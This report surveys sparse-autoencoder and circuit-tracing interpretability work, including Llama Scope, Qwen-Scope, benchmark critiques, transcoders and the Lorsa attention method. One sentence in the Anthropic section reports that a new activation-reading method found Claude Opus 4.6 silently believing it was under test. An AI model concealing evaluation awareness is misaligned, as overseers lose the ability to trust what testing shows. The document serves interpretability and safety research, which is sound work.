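Llama Scope most closely resembles Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had published a few months earlier for its open Gemma 2 models. Both suites cover every layer of their main models, at the same kinds of site within each layer. Gemma Scope also covers more than one model size, and at some layers it includes SAEs with about a million features, compared with the Fudan group's maximum of 131,072. It uses activation thresholds from the start of training, while the Fudan group converts its SAEs to use them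 at the end. Llama Scope's main contribution was that a university laboratory with less computing power than Google provided this coverage for a Llama model, which many researchers were already using.

In February 2025 the group released Llama Scope R1, a set of SAEs for a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* (2025) lets visitors browse them. The group trained some of the SAEs on 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, and others on an equal mix of that material and general web text. The data matters because an SAE can only learn features for things that occur in its training text.

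One feature at layer 15 has the description "mathematical expressions or calculations involving variables and constants" on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini wrote this description, and the page shows no score for how well it predicts when the feature is active. Such labels are convenient for starting a search, but researchers should check one before relying on it.

OpenMOSS's model card lists the original *Llama Scope* suite under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The suite works with Neuronpedia and SAELens, a library researchers use to load SAEs. Outsiders can therefore study the features without repeating the training, which is the most expensive part.

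### The case against SAEs

By the time Llama Scope R1 came out, researchers had begun to ask whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. AxBench, a benchmark published by Stanford researchers in January 2025, used Google's Gemma 2 models to compare methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering, or pushing the model's output towards a concept, as InferAligner does with refusals. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and a difference between average activations, like the one behind InferAligner's detector, worked well for detection. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

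In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve classification. Their baseline was logistic regression, a simple linear probe that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected SAEs to help in difficult conditions, such as when examples are scarce or some labels are wrong. Averaged across datasets, the SAE versions did worse than the baseline in every condition. SAEs also looked promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but the team then achieved similar results without them.

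The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. This is a warning about the whole literature, because a paper that compares SAEs only with a weak alternative will tend to make them look better than they are.

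Google DeepMind's change of mind was especially significant. In an earlier progress update, its interpretability team had named two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported that they had tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They tested on requests unlike those in training, where a detector based on a few meaningful features might be expected to work better. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. As a result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

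The result isn't very surprising in hindsight, because an SAE discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, while a probe on the raw activations can use all of it. The layer 15 test in *Llama Scope* gives some idea of how much information an SAE can lose.

### The replies

Some defenders of SAEs argued that the steering tests had picked the wrong features. A feature may respond reliably to a concept in the text yet have little effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov made this point in 2025 and found that choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two to three times, which made SAEs competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This is a good answer to part of AxBench's criticism, but it doesn't show that SAEs beat a well-written prompt.

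Another reply was that the classification experiments mainly tested the idea that a classifier generalises better if it relies on a few understandable concepts. That idea could be false even if SAEs find exactly the right concepts, in which case the problem would be with using interpretability to improve classification, rather than with SAEs specifically.

In practice, the more important difference may be that a probe needs someone to specify the question and collect labelled examples. An SAE needs neither, so it can find something that nobody thought to look for. Detecting harmful requests suits a probe because the target is already known. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed that SAEs might be useful elsewhere. But usefulness for discovery is hard to measure, and finding many interesting features does not by itself show how a model behaves.

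### Where the laboratories stand in late 2026

Google DeepMind moved further away from SAEs in December 2025, when its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design more complicated ones only when those fail.

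Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for seven of the company's own models, the largest with 35 billion weights. The suite contains 544 SAEs, counting one per layer and two versions for each model. They use the Top-K design with K set to 50 or 100. Qwen-Scope covers more models than Llama Scope but, unlike Llama Scope, includes only SAEs for the residual stream.

The Qwen team wants SAEs to help build models as well as study them. In one example, a model given an English prompt unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer. The researchers ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, and the answer then stayed in English. Activating another feature made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style. Neither example compares steering with a plain instruction in the prompt, which did best in AxBench.

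The team also uses features in training, which, unlike InferAligner, changes the model's weights. To discourage unwanted language switching, it fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty on language-specific features. To stop endless repetition, it strengthens features linked to repetition so that the model produces bad examples that are otherwise rare, then uses those examples in reinforcement learning to teach the model what to avoid.

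*Qwen-Scope* also proposes using features to compare benchmarks. Two questions can require the same steps, such as one asking what percentage of someone's thread is blue and another asking what percentage of someone else's socks are red. If the later questions in a benchmark activate almost no features that earlier ones had not, many of them are probably redundant. Alibaba Cloud (2026) is promoting its own release when it says interpretability could become "one of the core engines driving model evolution", but the release does show that a major developer thinks SAEs are worth the cost of training at scale.

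Anthropic still uses SAEs, though it has added other ways to read activations. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* and reported early work on a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had presented a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of another tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts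 a model represents partway through its layers.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the Anthropic team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, the goal SAEs were designed for. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text will catch less. This makes examining activations more urgent, but the team now cares more about finding and explaining bad behaviour than about cataloguing every feature.

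The most basic challenge to SAEs comes from Goodfire, an American interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including a car-detecting circuit that Cammarata helped find. In this view, the concepts that seemed unrelated within one neuron were mostly extensions of a single concept. One neuron, for instance, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative sides separately. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

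*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the two companies discussed a possible acquisition or partnership.

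If Goodfire is right, SAEs on MLP blocks solve a much smaller problem than most researchers thought. The argument applies less strongly to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Each of its 4,096 numbers mixes contributions from many blocks. Qiu's group has continued to break models down into sparse parts, with Llama Scope 2 and Lorsa, a replacement for attention layers.

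## How the group traces a computation through a model

A list of features shows which concepts are active on a token, but not how the model got from one to the next. If a feature for Texas is active halfway through the model and a feature for Austin is active later, the first may have produced the second, or both may respond to something else in the text. A circuit is the chain of features and components that produces an output. Zhengfu He leads the group's work on circuits, and Qiu is the last author of its main papers.

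### Adding up contributions in a small Othello model

Researchers usually found circuits by activation patching, which replaces one activation with zero or an average value, runs the model again, and measures how much the output changes. The altered activations may be unlike any the model normally produces, and later parts of the model sometimes compensate for the missing piece, which hides its importance. The method also needs a new run for every component.

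In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits without patching. They studied a 1.2-million-weight model trained to make legal moves in Othello, a board game where players flip opposing pieces trapped in a line between two of their own. The team trained a sparse dictionary, the kind of feature list an SAE learns, on the output of each block that adds to the residual stream. Because the residual stream is the sum of these outputs, the input to any block is a sum of features from earlier blocks, apart from reconstruction error.

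An attention block consists of several heads. Each head decides which earlier tokens to read, using its query and key weights, and what to copy from them, using its value and output weights. Once the head has decided where to look, the copying is linear, so the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is a simple product:

contribution = A · f · (e · W d)

Here A is the share of the head's attention that goes to the earlier token, f is how active the earlier feature is at that token, and d is that feature's direction. W is the head's copying weights, and e is the direction that the later feature reads from.

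MLP blocks are not linear, because each neuron's response depends on everything else in its input. The team held each neuron's gate at the value it had on the text being analyzed and treated the rest as linear. For 180 features, the team compared the top five contributors found this way with those found by removing features one at a time. The overlap between the two lists (shared entries divided by all entries) averaged 0.68. The approximation works less well when one feature activates another by switching off a neuron that was suppressing it.

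The dictionaries recovered every type of feature that earlier researchers had found in Othello models with probes, such as whose piece is on a square and whether a move is legal. In one circuit, the model computed part of the board state by combining information from three successive moves. One head attended to the current player's moves and another to the opponent's, and other heads contributed almost nothing. In a second circuit, an MLP block detected a flipped piece by combining three features, one for each of three moves along a line. Two heads jointly activated one of these features. The group took this as an example of attention superposition, in which one unit of attention behaviour is spread over several heads.

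### Making the path linear with transcoders

Three months later the group moved to a real language model, OpenAI's early GPT-2 Small. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, replaced each MLP block with a transcoder, which reads the block's input and predicts its output through a sparse list of features. Other researchers developed transcoders at about the same time. With the attention patterns held fixed, the activation of each feature becomes

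f_later = ReLU(k_1 f_1 + k_2 f_2 + …)

where each k measures how strongly an earlier feature pushes the later one up or down. If two earlier features have activations of 3 and 2, and their k values are 0.5 and −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5, and the later feature's activation is 1. For a path that runs directly into a transcoder, k depends only on the two features' learned directions, so it is the same for every text. A path through a real MLP block has no such fixed strength.

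A single prediction involves too many active features for a person to read. The team's pruning method, Hierarchical Attribution, works backwards from the output, dropping weak features as it reaches them, so earlier features get no credit for effects that passed through a dropped one. On 20 test sentences, this kept more of the output for a given number of features than the usual method, which calculates all the contributions before pruning.

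The graph itself needs no linear approximation, as Ge and colleagues stress, but its sums are exact only for a simplified version of GPT-2. The transcoders approximate the MLP blocks, and the team removes whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct because nobody can interpret it.

The method showed what an attention head copied and why it attended to that position. In a sentence that contains "WebM" twice, GPT-2 has to predict "M" after the second "Web". A head copies the answer from the first "M". It attends there because a "Web" feature on the current token matches a feature on the first "M" that marks the previous token as "Web".

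Another result agreed with a well-known finding and added detail to it. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". Researchers already knew which attention heads were involved. Swapping the first two names changes the features the model uses, even though the heads stay the same. When "Mary" follows "and", the model relies on a feature for a name in that position. When "Mary" comes first, it relies on a feature for the likely main subject of the text. Studies of heads alone had missed that the model reaches the same answer in two ways. The group warned that its circuits describe particular inputs and may not hold for others.

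### The challenge from ordinary neurons

Work from 2026 casts doubt on a premise of the argument for transcoders, that an MLP block's own neurons are too hard to interpret to be useful. Other researchers have found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse and faithful as those made of learned features, at least in some settings. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In later layers, these copies account for around half of all feature activity.

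The remaining features look less trustworthy because they vary more from one training run to the next and respond to small input changes differently from the MLP block they replace. A transcoder can therefore give nearly the same output as the block while computing it in another way, which is a serious problem for anyone studying how the original model works.

In the same study, the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a small linear correction for their combined output. The resulting model matched the original model's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP output more accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the MLP output.

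Transcoders still have an advantage with narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. Copies of neurons are also much rarer in early layers. So transcoders seem most useful in early layers and for very specific concepts, while in later layers a researcher could reasonably start with the neurons.

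### Attention superposition and Lorsa

In April 2025 the group published a separate method for attention, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that attention heads can be overloaded just as neurons can, because one head may do several jobs and several heads may share one.

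The Fudan team gives several pieces of evidence for attention superposition. Some heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also help with acronyms and with copying. Researchers who tried to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed with more than 90% of them. Anthropic researchers built a small artificial case in which two heads carried five units of behaviour, which proves that attention superposition is possible but not that it is common. The Fudan team also found that about 25% of the units Lorsa learned were spread over several of the original heads. This figure is more informative, but it depends on Lorsa having found the right units, and it suggests that most units sit mainly in one head.

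Lorsa replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of simpler heads. A normal head in Llama-3.1-8B copies 128 numbers from each token it reads, while a Lorsa head copies only one. At token i, the head computes

z_i = A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_ii v_i

where v_j is the number it reads from token j and A_ij is the share of attention it gives to that token. It then adds z_i times a single fixed direction to the residual stream. This follows from the idea that each feature is one direction, so a head that writes only one direction should be easier to interpret. The terms of the sum also show which earlier tokens produced the result.

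For Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads in each layer become about 32,000. On each token, only the 128 heads with the largest z stay active, much as a Top-K SAE keeps its strongest features. Training needs no sparsity penalty and minimises only the difference from the original layer's output:

loss = ‖Lorsa(x) − attention(x)‖²

The team also tried to simplify the query and key weights, but performance dropped sharply. Full-size query and key weights take about a million numbers per head, so giving each of 32,000 heads its own set would need more than 30 billion weights in a single layer. Instead, 128 Lorsa heads share each set, which leaves 256 sets per layer. Heads that share a set attend to the same tokens and differ only in what they read and write. The team acknowledges that this makes it harder to interpret each head independently.

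Even with sharing, a Lorsa layer has 512 million weights, eight times the 64 million in the original. Replacing attention in all 32 layers takes about 16 billion weights, roughly twice the total in Llama-3.1-8B.

For example, when the model reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the final token. One is active when that number is between 27 and 43, one when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 6 meets both last-digit conditions, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. Together the six heads specify both numbers, though no single head represents either one exactly. The team found these heads by removing Lorsa heads and measuring how the model's behaviour changed, so the heads influence the answer.

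Other Lorsa heads track a theme. One attends to words related to the presidency from every later position in a sentence, which may help the model stay on topic.

The team compared Lorsa with SAEs by automatically testing how well a language model could explain what each head or feature responds to. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, lower in 3 and tied in 15. One of those differences would be expected by chance, so the two methods are about equally interpretable. The test used Pythia-160M, which is 50 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and the result may not carry over to the larger model. Lorsa's main advantage is for tracing, because each Lorsa head has only one attention pattern to explain, while an SAE feature may depend on many heads with different patterns.

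Most of the heads Lorsa learned were inactive, as were most features in SAEs trained on attention outputs. In August 2025 the group identified a cause, which OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* page summarises: attention outputs occupy relatively few of the available dimensions. Suppose the outputs all lie close to a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. A feature that starts pointing away from the sheet will rarely be among the strongest, so it tends to stay inactive. The group's remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts the features in the dimensions the outputs use, so that more of them can learn something.

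A more direct way to simplify attention is to change the model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that removes all but about 0.4% of the connections between tokens in models with up to 7 billion weights, without raising their prediction loss. The resulting circuits are part of the trained model itself, so researchers don't have to check whether a replacement is faithful to it. But the extra training may have changed how the model works, which matters to someone investigating a model that people already use. Lorsa approximates the original model without changing it.

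### Complete replacement models

On 12 February 2026, the group announced complete replacement models in a post titled *Bridging the Attention Gap*. These models use sparse substitutes for both kinds of block, with transcoders replacing the MLP blocks and Lorsa replacing attention.

The approach that Anthropic had made popular a year earlier does not explain attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute directly to several later layers, and draws the result as an attribution graph. It keeps the original attention patterns. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a graph can show information moving from "Dallas" to the final token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

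Anthropic's researchers had also been working on this. They first tried their own "Attention Replacement Layer", they write in the Transformer Circuits Thread, but got messy results and turned to narrower studies. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) explained attention patterns through pairs of features and added this information to the graphs. Both laboratories can now partly explain why a head attends where it does. The main difference is that the Fudan group also breaks the heads into smaller units.

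The explanation uses the same matching of features as the "WebM" example. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one on the token doing the looking and one on the token it might read:

score = Σ f_p · g_q · m_pq

Here f_p and g_q are the two features' activations, and m_pq measures how well they match under the head's query and key weights. The formula accounts for each score separately, but the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The group had already noted this limit in its Othello paper.

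Anyone can try the method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate the graphs, including one for the Dallas question. Circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent Lorsa heads. Clicking on a triangle shows the features and pairs of features that most influenced its attention. The release is called Llama Scope 2, although the model is not a Llama. Neuronpedia's *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* page lists about 16,000 Lorsa heads for one layer, with 64 active at a time.

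The group also publishes its training software, *Llamascopium*, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. That fits Qiu's 2023 argument for Chinese technology at every level. The software's suggested citation lists eight people, including He but not Qiu.

Replacing every block makes the graph easier to read but raises more doubt about its faithfulness to the original model. Small errors in one layer can affect all later layers, and a replacement trained only to match outputs may compute them differently, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with transcoders. Matching the original's predictions is therefore necessary but not enough. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page, where people generate the graphs, gives no measure of how closely the replacement follows Qwen. A careful user should treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features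 in the original model.

Some researchers avoid the problem by not using a replacement. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which uses a single run of the original model to identify what caused each attention head to attend where it did. OpenAI instead trained a small model for Python code with most of its weights set to zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace.

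### Features during training and in other architectures

All these methods analyze a finished model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied when features first appear during training. They used a crosscoder, a single dictionary for all the saved snapshots of a model, in which each feature has its own direction at every snapshot. Training a separate SAE on each snapshot would produce lists of features that are hard to match up. A feature contributes almost nothing before the model starts to learn it, and its direction grows longer as the model learns it. The examples range from features for a single word to one for the concept of a magazine. The team divides pre-training into a statistical learning phase and a later feature learning phase.

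In 2024 the group also compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. They found that the two have similar features and circuits.
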